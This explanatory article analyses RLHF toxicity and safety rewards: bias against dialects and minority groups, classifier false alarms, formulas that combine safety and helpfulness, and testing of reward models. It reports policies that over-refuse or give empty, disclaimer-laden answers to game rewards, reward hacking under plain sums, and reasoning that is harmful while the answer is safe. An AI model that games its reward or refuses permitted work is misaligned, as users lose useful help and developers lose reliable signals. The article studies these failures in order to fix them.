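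People who read the filtered model's output barely noticed its loss of knowledge. Their average rating for consistency with the prompt fell from 0.92 to 0.90, and for comprehensibility from 0.98 to 0.97. Ratings of fluency and relevance can therefore fail to reveal a large loss of knowledge.

Filtering also worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans were the easiest to predict before filtering, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but filtering raised their loss the most. Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than tweets in a dialect associated with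 white Americans (5.53 compared with 4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in GPT-2 with four detoxification methods: fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, steering with PPLM, steering with a second small language model (GeDi), and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in mainstream English, but by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Stronger steering widened this gap. Without detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on mainstream English, and with GeDi at a high setting it was almost 400 times as high.

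Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations of half-finished tweets with those of ordinary GPT-2. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the tweets were in African American English. One tweet, about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, broke off at "I might be a Virgin". PPLM continued it with "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'". When the same tweet was in mainstream English, PPLM had the speaker try to get the man to leave her alone.

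Xu and colleagues attribute these failures to known biases in toxicity labels, which arise partly because annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. All four methods learned from such labels and reduced quality on African American English, so the problem doesn't depend on a particular technique.

### False alarms when toxicity is already low

Welbl and colleagues then checked whether low automatic scores matched human judgments. At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per model, a sample that deliberately included many with high Perspective scores. On average, people also rated the detoxified models as less toxic. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the share that people considered toxic fell as detoxification got stronger, and after the strongest measures most of these high scores were false positives.

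This would happen even if the classifier never changed. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of civil ones. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, about 10% of the flags are false. If training reduces the toxic share to 0.2%, about 86% of the flags are false, because so few toxic outputs remain.

The continuations still flagged as toxic clustered around certain subjects. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged only 34% to be toxic and another 34% unclear.

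Perspective's scores also differed from human ratings when the dialect changed. When the strictly filtered model continued tweets in African American English, 22% of prompts led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 14% for white-aligned English. People rated a sample of 100 continuations per dialect, and their average toxicity scores were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

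In RLHF, a toxicity classifier's false alarms would have more influence on training as the policy improved. Late in training, most of the answers that lose reward could be harmless ones about particular groups, and the policy would then raise its average score further mainly by saying less about those groups.

### What carries over to RLHF

The bias in the labels applies most directly to RLHF, because developers can use the same kind of classifier as a reward model. The sizes of the effects don't apply, because the methods work differently. Filtering the training data prevents a model from learning something, while RLHF starts with a model that has already learned it and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to its old behaviour. PPLM and GeDi change word choices during generation, without RLHF training.

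Perplexity is also harder to interpret after RLHF. Training a policy to produce certain answers makes other text less probable, so its perplexity on tweets can rise even if it can still interpret them correctly. In Faal and Schmitt's RL experiment, the perplexity of the model's own continuations rose for prompts about some groups and fell for others.

A small change in loss is no reassurance. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, it can raise the loss per token on a document of $n$ tokens by at most

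$$-\frac{\ln\epsilon}{n}$$

A filter that rejected 99% of texts about female actors and accepted everything else would almost remove the subject from the output. Yet on a 100-token text about a female actor, it would raise the loss per token by at most 0.046. A policy that learned the same avoidance through RLHF could look equally harmless when measured by loss per token.

More recent evidence about dialect is indirect because it does not isolate the effect of a toxicity reward. Mire and colleagues cite two 2024 papers on models trained with human preferences. Ryan and colleagues found that this training affected several global English dialects unequally, and Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed worse in some dialects than in others.

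In their own dialect tests, Mire and colleagues measured reward models' scores, not the behavior of trained policies. A more direct test would be to train the same policy with and without a toxicity reward and compare the content of its answers in each dialect.

### Separating intended from unintended loss

A developer might argue that some of this loss is intended, because getting worse at predicting abuse is an improvement and nobody needs a long answer to a request for hate speech. The 2021 figures partly support this, since the strictest filter raised the model's loss far more on toxic documents than on civil ones. The repaired TARS model also varied the length of its answers sensibly, averaging 165 tokens for hate speech and 609 for questions that call for qualified advice on Sorry-Bench, a set of harmful or risky requests.

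But toxic documents are rare. In C4, about 0.6% of documents have a toxicity score of at least 0.5, while about 57% score no more than 0.1. If the documents are of similar length, the smaller rise in loss on the civil group adds about 18 times as much to the overall loss as the larger rise on the toxic group, so most of the damage that Welbl and colleagues measured was to text that nobody had a reason to remove. The refusal to explain how to shoot a goal likewise removed nothing harmful. Even the loss on the toxic group wasn't all intended, because a document with an insult in it may also contain useful facts.

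To separate the two kinds of loss, a developer would have to look inside the answers. Annotators could take the reference model's answers to a set of prompts and divide each one into separate points. They would mark a point as acceptable if it is correct, relevant and neither abusive nor harmful, and as unacceptable if it is abusive or harmful. They would then check which points appear in the trained policy's answers, without knowing which reward model had trained it. This gives two rates:

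$$R_{\text{acceptable}}=\frac{\text{acceptable points that remain}}{\text{acceptable points before training}},\qquad R_{\text{unacceptable}}=\frac{\text{unacceptable points that remain}}{\text{unacceptable points before training}}$$

The rude reply about the smoke alarm contains two acceptable points (change the battery, hold the test button) and an unacceptable one (the insult). A polite rewrite would keep 100% of the acceptable points and 0% of the unacceptable ones. A refusal would keep 0% of both, but a toxicity classifier could give it the same reward as the rewrite. Comparing the share of acceptable points kept across prompts that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention would show whether some users lose more useful content than others.

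This measurement wouldn't prove that the toxicity reward caused the loss, because any RL training can change what a policy includes in its answers. To show the cause, the developer would need a second policy, trained on the same prompts to a similar KL divergence but with a reward that ignores toxicity. None of the studies above counted content in this way.

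## Ways to reward safety and content together

A developer can score civility and informativeness separately and combine the scores with a formula. This avoids the interference that Tanwar and Atanasova found when a single reward model learns from both kinds of comparison. However, some formulas give an empty answer the highest reward.

The three summaries of the angry support chat illustrate this. Suppose each summary has a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. Safety here means civil wording, although most of the studies below measured harmfulness. A is accurate but insulting, with $s = 0.1$ and $h = 0.9$. B is accurate and civil, with 0.9 for both. C is civil but almost empty, with $s = 1.0$ and $h = 0.1$. The last column of the table gives C's probability at the optimum, with β at 0.05 and the same reference probabilities as before (50% for A, 30% for B and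 20% for C).

| Reward | A | B | C | Probability of C at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 83% |
| Weighted sum, 90% safety | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 45% |
| Weighted sum, 50% safety | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 | below 0.1% |
| Product, $s \times h$ | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 | below 0.1% |

When safety has 90% of the weight, C gains 0.09 points over B for being slightly more civil and loses only 0.08 for leaving out the facts. C scores higher than B whenever safety has more than eight ninths of the weight. Multiplying the two scores avoids this because C's low helpfulness score cuts its reward to a tenth of its safety score.

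Equal weights work in this example partly because neither score can exceed 1. Many reward models output logits instead. B's two scores of 0.9 would then become 2.2 each, for a total of 4.4. If the safety model is 99.9% confident that C is civil, C gets 6.9 for safety and −2.2 for helpfulness, for a total of 4.7. C, the empty summary, then wins even with equal weights.

### Weighted sums and Fine-Grained RLHF

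Developers can also split content into several qualities, each with its own reward model. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did this for a small model that answered questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked the errors in its answers, and the team trained three reward models on these marks. One checked each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons, for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. Another checked each sentence for false or unverifiable claims. Both gave +1 for a pass and −1 for an error. The third gave the whole answer a completeness score, which it learned from comparisons. Apart from the KL penalty, the total reward was

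$$r(x,y)=w_1\sum_{i}R_{\text{relevance}}(x,y,i)+w_2\sum_{j}R_{\text{facts}}(x,y,j)+w_3\,R_{\text{complete}}(x,y)$$

where $i$ counts the parts of sentences and $j$ counts the sentences. The team kept $w_2$ at 0.5 and $w_3$ at 0.3, and tried three values for the relevance weight $w_1$.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
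| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

A higher relevance weight made answers shorter, less complete and less factual. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance model discouraged the policy from quoting background information from the passages. The arithmetic supports this. A true but irrelevant sentence with two parts gains 0.5 points for its facts and loses twice the relevance weight, so its net reward is −0.3 at a weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3, and +0.1 at 0.2.

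The same reward models that trained the policies also produced the percentages and completeness scores in the table. The researchers also read 30 examples, and 24 followed the pattern. When they removed a reward model, the quality it had measured got much worse. Without the relevance model, answers grew to an average length of 179 and copied large amounts of text from the passages. Without the factuality model, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and invented many facts.

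Annotators also compared these policies with one trained on overall preferences from the same workers. They judged the policy with three rewards more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest ties. The margin was narrower for overall quality, where they judged it better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%. Separate rewards may help partly because specific questions are easier to learn. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of its pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model on its own pairs.

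The question-answering experiment had no toxicity reward. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues used Perspective API to detoxify GPT-2, either scoring each whole continuation or scoring the text again after every sentence. In the sentence-level version, each sentence's reward was the drop in toxicity that it caused:

$$r_j=t(y_1,\ldots,y_{j-1})-t(y_1,\ldots,y_j)$$

Here $t$ is the toxicity of the text so far. The sentence-level rewards for a continuation add up to the whole-text reward, $1-t(y)$, plus a constant, so the main difference is when the policy receives them. If the third sentence contains an insult, the penalty arrives at the end of that sentence, so PPO can more easily link the penalty to the insult.

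The whole-text reward cut the average maximum toxicity over four continuations from 0.192 to 0.130 but raised perplexity from 9.6 to 11.8. The sentence-level reward cut toxicity to 0.081 and raised perplexity only to 9.8. Perspective scored toxicity for both the reward and the evaluation, and the team didn't measure content. More precise penalties could help a policy drop an insult and keep the facts around it, but the policy would still get no reward for those facts.

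### Reducing the reward for scores that are already high

In a plain sum, a very high safety score can make up for a very low helpfulness score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by transforming each score before adding it. They call an answer good on some quality if people would choose it over a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$. If judgements of safety and helpfulness are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probability that the answer is good on both is the product of the two probabilities. The reward is the logarithm of that product:

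$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r_s(x,y)-r_s^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)+\log\sigma\big(r_h(x,y)-r_h^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

An answer that matches the reference on safety gets −0.69 for that term, and the safest possible answer gets 0. Being safer than the reference can therefore add at most 0.69 points, while the penalty for being unhelpful has no limit. If the scores in the summary example are probabilities of being good, B gets −0.21, C −2.30 and A −2.41. Greater confidence that C is civil can't raise its reward.

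Wang and colleagues give an example in which the two methods disagree. One answer has a 90% chance of being good on each quality, and another has 45% on one and 99% on the other. A sum of logits gives both answers the same reward. With β = 1, the transformed sum multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by about 1.8, compared with the reference model.

To test the method, the team trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with reward models built on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. At every level of KL divergence, the transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum the team found. The gap was largest for policies that had moved far from the original model, where the plain sum led to reward hacking.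 When the team trained for harmlessness alone, the transformation also made the policy less likely to give the common safe-sounding non-answer of telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

The combined test used only prompts from the helpfulness data, so it gives little evidence of how these policies handle harmful requests. The larger reward model also learned from the same comparisons as the smaller ones. If crowdworkers' choices had led all of them to score bare refusals highly, the evaluation would not have detected this.

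The choice of reference answer also affects the results. For harmlessness alone, the team used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, so an answer was safe enough if it scored as well as a refusal. For helpfulness alone, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the original model's scores on each prompt. Replacing these with a fixed reference score of zero for every prompt gave worse results than no transformation.

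Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a similar idea from economics, where an extra slice of bread is worth much more to a starving person than to someone who has plenty. In the version they chose, a harmlessness score $r$ becomes

$$f(r)=\begin{cases}\ln(r+1), & r>0\\[2pt] 2r, & r\le 0\end{cases}$$

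A harmlessness score of −3 becomes −6, while a score of +3 becomes only 1.4. Researchers added the transformed score to an unchanged helpfulness score and used the sum to train Gemma 2B, a small Google model. An LLM judge compared its answers with those of a model trained on the sum of the original scores. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed score won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

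The plain sum weighted both scores equally and still produced empty answers. When asked how to check whether a surge protector works, the model trained on it requested clarification, wished the user well and added that it was not a doctor. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, disclaimers raised the harmlessness score, and smiley faces and phrases such as "I hope this helps!" raised the helpfulness score. The model trained on the transformed reward suggested plugging the surge protector in to see if it lit up, which isn't a thorough test but does address the question.

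Another result suggests the method is fragile. When the team removed the doubled penalty for negative scores but kept the logarithm for positive ones, the win rate on helpfulness fell from 52% to 7%. They attribute this to much more evasive answers, but don't explain why a weaker penalty for harmful answers would make the model more evasive. Keeping the doubled penalty and removing the logarithm raised the helpfulness win rate to 60% and lowered the harmlessness win rate to 65%, so the logarithm was not keeping answers helpful in this experiment. The team used one small model and notes that the results were sensitive to such settings.

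### Different rewards for different prompts

Another option is to use one score at a time and let a rule decide which. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}s(x,y), & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } s(x,y)<0.15\\[2pt] h(x,y), & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This rule works well on the summary example without a safety tag. A's safety score of 0.1 is below the threshold, so its reward is 0.1. B and C have safety scores above the threshold, so their rewards are their helpfulness scores, 0.9 and 0.1. B gets by far the highest reward, and C gains nothing from being slightly more civil.

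With a safety tag, only the safety scores count. C gets 1.0 and B gets 0.9, so the optimum matches the "safety only" row of the table, with an 83% chance of the empty summary. This would not happen if Meta's safety model scored fuller safe answers above empty ones, but the rule doesn't ensure that. The separate safety reward in TARS had the same weakness.

The threshold also creates a sudden jump in reward. An insulting summary with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, but if a small rewording raises the safety score to 0.16, the reward becomes its helpfulness score of 0.9. On untagged prompts, making the summary more civil then brings no further reward. A developer would have to set the threshold high enough to exclude every unacceptably rude answer, then check how many acceptable answers fall below it.

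A more detailed approach is to write down what a good response to each kind of prompt looks like. OpenAI did this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), which distinguishes hard refusals, soft refusals and compliance. The paper breaks the rules for each into short statements, called propositions, that a language model can check separately. For example, the model can check whether a response insults or threatens the user, criticises the user's values, cites a safety policy, or adds anything to a brief refusal.

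Insults and threats are unacceptable in both kinds of refusal, and citing the policy is undesirable in all three kinds of response. A user who asks how to kill themselves should get a soft refusal, and the model trained with these rules began its reply with sympathy.

With such rules, the reward can distinguish a rude refusal from a polite answer that helps someone cause harm, whereas a single safety score might rate both as bad. But the propositions mostly describe tone and form, so a developer would still need another score to measure whether a compliant answer is correct and complete.

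### Safe RLHF and the moving multiplier

A developer can set a limit on harm and let training find the weight for safety, instead of fixing that weight in advance. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Training then maximises the average reward, subject to the average cost staying at or below a limit $d$.

A limit needs a meaningful zero point, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. The cost model therefore also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the loss for a pair in which $y_u$ is less safe than $y_v$:

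$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_u)-c(x,y_v)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\ell_u\,c(x,y_u)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\ell_v\,c(x,y_v)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the cost, and $\ell$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term trains the model to rank the two responses, and the others push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it.

Training combines the two scores using a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda$ that changes during the run. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes it, leaving aside the KL penalty, the objective is

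$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)\,\big]$$

The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$. In its simplest form, the second update is

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\bar c-d)\big)$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the policy's answers cost more than the limit on average, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more in the next policy update. If they cost less, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. *Safe RLHF* estimates the average cost from a moving average of recent outputs, so $\lambda$ responds with some delay and may overshoot.

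In the summary example, a cost of $1-s$ is 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. B has a higher combined score, $h-\lambda c$, than A for any positive $\lambda$. C scores higher than B only when $\lambda$ is above 8. This is the same threshold as before, because a $\lambda$ of 8 gives safety eight ninths of the total weight.

Whether $\lambda$ gets that high depends on the limit $d$. If $d$ is 0.1, a policy that always writes B meets the limit, so $\lambda$ need not keep rising. If $d$ is 0.05, even B exceeds it. Without a KL penalty, the best policy then writes B half the time and the empty summary the other half. So when the safest informative answer exceeds the limit, the policy has to give some empty answers.

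A loose limit can allow some insulting summaries because it applies only to the average cost. With $d$ at 0.2, the policy could write the insulting summary one time in eight and B the rest of the time without exceeding the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that change the limit. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD places a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

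*Safe RLHF* also keeps a growing $\lambda$ from weakening the KL penalty. It adds half of the penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divides the combined update by $1+\lambda$, so the KL penalty has the same weight whether $\lambda$ is 0 or 8. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier when it tests a related algorithm on a very small language model. In the summary example, a cap below 8 would keep B ahead of C, although the policy might then exceed the cost limit.

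*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF lowered Alpaca-7B's harmfulness scores on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and raised its helpfulness scores. Both scores come from the learned cost and reward models, so they don't show how much more information the answers contained.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI used a product for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a change from training a model to decide whether to refuse a request to training it to be as helpful as possible within a safety policy. They call such answers safe-completions. The reward is

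$$r=h\cdot s$$

with both scores between 0 and 1. A response that fully follows the policy gets 1 for safety, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline cases fall in between.

A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, clearly explaining a refusal, or offering useful, safe alternatives. A bare refusal earns almost no more reward than dangerous instructions, because the reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, and a score close to zero on either brings the reward close to zero.

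These invented scores apply to the earlier example of a request to silence every alarm in a block of flats. Working instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so their reward is 0. "I can't help with that" might get 0.05 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.05. A refusal that explains the danger and offers help with false alarms might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The fuller refusal now gets by far the highest reward.

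Multiplying the scores can still favor a harmful reply, however. A reply that hints at how to disable the alarms could get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, giving it a reward of 0.63, slightly higher than the safe refusal's. To prevent this, the safety model has to score partial assistance low enough, or the helpfulness model has to score good refusals higher.

Multiplying scores also requires them to have a true zero. Doubling every helpfulness score doesn't change which response wins, so the units matter less than in a sum. But adding a constant to every score can change the winner, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one. A developer therefore has to convert raw Bradley–Terry scores before multiplying them, for instance with the σ function.

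#### How OpenAI tested safe-completions

The reward is only one part of OpenAI's method. Before RL, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. The earlier method had taught the model either to comply or to refuse. OpenAI also revised its policy on illicit behaviour to allow a general overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions.

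Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training by applying each to a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The two models had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers per prompt, and used a reasoning model to grade the answers.

The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illicit behaviour. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The helpfulness gains on other prompts were small.

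The grading scale helps explain that difference. A hard refusal gets 1, general safety advice gets 2, and concrete alternatives can get 3. A model trained to add advice and alternatives to its refusals should therefore score well, even if the user learns little about the original question. The helpfulness averages also leave out unsafe answers, so each model's average covers a somewhat different set of answers.

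As a more independent check, three to five people compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. The share rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

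If each prompt counted as one independent rating, the safety gap of three percentage points would be about three standard errors. Yuan and colleagues describe the two models as matched on safety and emphasise the gain in helpfulness. They found the same pattern with GPT-5 Thinking, which scored 90% for safety and 56% for helpfulness, against 85% and 32% for the older o3. Those two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the training method.

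OpenAI evaluated its own method in all of these tests. The controlled comparison changed both the fine-tuning examples and the reward, so it is evidence for the two changes together and can't show how much multiplying the scores contributed. A developer could measure that by replacing the product with a weighted sum of the same scores and keeping everything else the same. The tests mainly concern harmfulness, although the larger prompt set included some requests for hate speech.

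Yuan and colleagues point to a similar aim in Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports a preference for responses that follow the policy and are also more helpful. They note that Anthropic didn't explicitly optimise a combination of direct helpfulness, indirect helpfulness and harmfulness.

### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

All of these formulas give the response a single reward, except Fine-Grained RLHF, which uses sentence-level rewards. Kim and Kumar needed opposite rewards for two parts of the same response, because they wanted their 1.5-billion-parameter model to explore harmful ideas in its reasoning and then answer safely. They hoped that considering how a request could be harmful would make the model better at recognising when a request was harmless.

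OpenAI's moderation service supplied both rewards on harmful prompts. With $m$ as the highest score in any harm category, the rewards for the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ were

$$r_{\text{reasoning}}=\min\big(m(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_{\text{answer}}=1-m(y)$$

The cap of 0.3 removed any incentive to make the reasoning extremely harmful. For harmless prompts, which made up half of the training set, the reward was the average of two scores, one from a general preference reward model and one from an LLM judge that checked for refusals.

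Adding the two rewards on harmful prompts hides how much each part of the response earned. Suppose one response gets 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.7 for its answer, while another gets 0 and 1.0. Both total 1.0, so GRPO gives all of their tokens the same advantage, although the first response explored more and the second has the better answer. Kim and Kumar first tried adding the rewards. Answers quickly became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, and this was the version in which harmful reasoning spread to ordinary requests.

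They then tried leaving out responses whose answers were already fully safe. The reward was meant to encourage more harmful reasoning, but this change made the reasoning less harmful over time because safe reasoning and safe answers tended to occur together in the starting model.

The final method, SEAR, calculates two advantages for each response to a harmful prompt. One compares the response's reasoning with that of the other responses in the group and applies only to the reasoning tokens. The other does the same for the answer. With this change, the reasoning became moderately more harmful and the answers stayed safe.

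| Reward on harmful prompts | Combined score for safety and compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.892 |
| Reasoning and answer, added together | 0.910 |
| Reasoning and answer, assigned separately | 0.930 |

Half of the score measures safety under two kinds of attack on HarmBench prompts, and the other half measures compliance with three sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The researchers averaged the weights of four training runs for each row, so the comparison depends less on a lucky run. About half of the total gain came from adding the reasoning reward and half from assigning the rewards separately. TARS-7B, a much larger model, scored 0.909.

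The researchers also replaced the beginning of each model's reasoning with harmful text written by another model. On harmful requests from the ClearHarm set, the average safety score of the answers was 0.901 for SEAR and 0.869 for the model trained with the answer-only reward. On harmful prompts from the Fortress set, the scores were 0.815 and 0.769. The moderation service that supplied the training reward also scored these answers.

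None of these figures measures informativeness, because a vague answer still counts as compliance. On harmful prompts, SEAR's answer reward gives no more credit for explanation than TARS's safety reward did. The reward for harmless prompts gives some credit for content through the preference reward model.

Researchers also disagree about whether harmful reasoning is acceptable if the answer is safe. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) count a response as a failure if its reasoning is unsafe but its answer is safe, or the reverse. In one eight-billion-parameter model, such mismatches rose from 2.6% to 33.2% of responses when an attacker supplied the start of the reasoning. Their method, SARA, rewards the model for recognising harmful intent in its reasoning and then answering safely. Their measure would often count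 the behaviour that SEAR's reward encourages as a failure. A developer who shows users the reasoning would have to score it for safety too, because it can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal.

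## Testing a reward model before training

A reward model can score a few hundred responses in minutes, and the scores can reveal faults that a developer would otherwise find only after training a policy. The developer first has to decide which responses should score higher.

### Writing down the intended preference

A useful statement of the preference names the users, lists the content that no answer may contain, and says how much rudeness or risk an informative answer may carry. For the company that summarises support chats, it might read:

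- Team leaders read the summaries and use them to decide on refunds.
- A summary must give the customer's complaint and request.
- It must never contain a slur, but it may say that the customer was angry.
- An accurate summary that repeats a mild insult is better than a civil one without the facts.

The last rule determines which should rank higher, summary A (accurate but insulting) or summary C (civil but almost empty). The civility score put C three points above A, while the preference score put A one point above C. Without such a rule, nobody can say which reward model is wrong. A company that sent the summaries to customers might choose the opposite rule.

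If the concern is harmfulness, the statement has to specify how much an answer may reveal about a risky subject, as OpenAI's revised policy on illicit behaviour does.

### How far annotators agree

People who follow the same written rules still disagree, and this limits the accuracy that any reward model can reach. Suppose that on every pair, each annotator independently makes the more common choice with probability $p$. Two annotators then agree with probability

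$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each labeller independently makes the more common choice with probability $p$, two labellers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 73% when $p$ is about 84%. Under this assumption, even a reward model that always made the more common choice would match a single labeller's choices only about 84% of the time.

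The limit is lower if annotators disagree mainly on certain pairs. If they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time, but the best possible accuracy would be 73%. An accuracy of 72% could therefore be 1 point below the limit or 12 points below it, depending on how the disagreement is distributed.

If 84% of people prefer the same response in a pair, the majority of three annotators will pick it 93% of the time, and the majority of five 97%. Adding annotators doesn't help when people are evenly split, because the pair has no right answer, so a team should leave such pairs out of the accuracy figure.

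Agreement also depends on how close the two responses are in quality. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, simulated annotators with the Bradley–Terry model. The simulated annotators chose a response that was one point better 88% of the time. At a gap of 0.2 points, the same formula gives 60%. A team should therefore measure agreement on its own test pairs, separately for each type of pair, instead of using a figure from another dataset.

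### Five responses to each prompt

A small team can test civility and content separately by writing five responses to each prompt. These are for the question about the gay neighbour who keeps getting abusive letters:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Civil, informative | "He should keep the letters and report them. The police may treat them as a hate crime." |
| Uncivil, informative | "He should keep the letters and report them, you clown. The police may treat them as a hate crime." |
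| Civil, empty | "That sounds hard. People in his position have many different options, and each situation is unique." |
| Uncivil, empty | "How should I know, you clown? People have options." |
| Refusal | "I can't help with abusive content." |

At least three people rank the five responses without seeing the scores. The reward model then scores them, and it gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the response that most annotators ranked higher. Five responses make ten pairs:

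| Type of pair | Pairs per prompt | Responses compared |
|---|---|---|
| Civility | 2 | Equally informative, one uncivil |
| Content | 2 | Equally civil, one empty |
| Trade-off | 1 | Uncivil and informative against civil and empty |
| Easy | 1 | Civil and informative against uncivil and empty |
| Refusal | 4 | The refusal against each of the others |

The test also needs some harmful prompts, such as the request to silence every alarm in a block of flats. Informative responses to these would contain dangerous instructions, so the reward model should score a refusal higher. A reward model that never favours a refusal could pass a test with only safe prompts. Safe prompts are still needed, because a model that scores every refusal highest could pass on harmful prompts alone, as the harmless-only models would have done on XSTest.

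A reward model can also get a good result by using a shortcut. If the informative response is always longer, a reward model that favours length will get every content pair right, so some of the empty responses should be the longest. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked the outputs of eight language models on 977 prompts, and found that the reward models slightly favoured text from the model they were built on. If one language model wrote all the informative responses and another wrote all the empty ones, the result could partly reflect this bias.

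Responses with faults added on purpose may make the test too easy. In Malik and colleagues' set of factual errors, reward models were worse at detecting errors that a language model had made on its own than errors it had been told to make. Razin and colleagues also point out that during RLHF the reward model scores only the policy's own responses to the training prompts, so its accuracy on other material can be misleading. For each prompt, a team could therefore include a few real responses from the policy and have the annotators rank them with the rest.

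### Reporting accuracy by type of pair

Suppose a reward model gets 95% of civility pairs right but only 40% of content pairs. If nine tenths of the test pairs concern civility, its overall accuracy is

$$0.9\times 95\%+0.1\times 40\%=89.5\%$$

With equal numbers of each type of pair, the same reward model would score 67.5%. The average depends on the mix of pairs, so a reward model can have a high average even if it ranks empty answers above informative ones more than half the time.

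A small number of content pairs makes this fault hard to confirm. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 400 pairs, the margin of error is 4.9 percentage points at an accuracy of 50% and 2.9 points at 90%. If only 40 of the 400 pairs test content, the margin around the 40% result is 15 points. The true figure could be anywhere from 25% to 55%, so the team couldn't tell whether the reward model favours empty answers or performs at chance. The overall figure of 89.5% would still have a margin of only three points and look quite precise.

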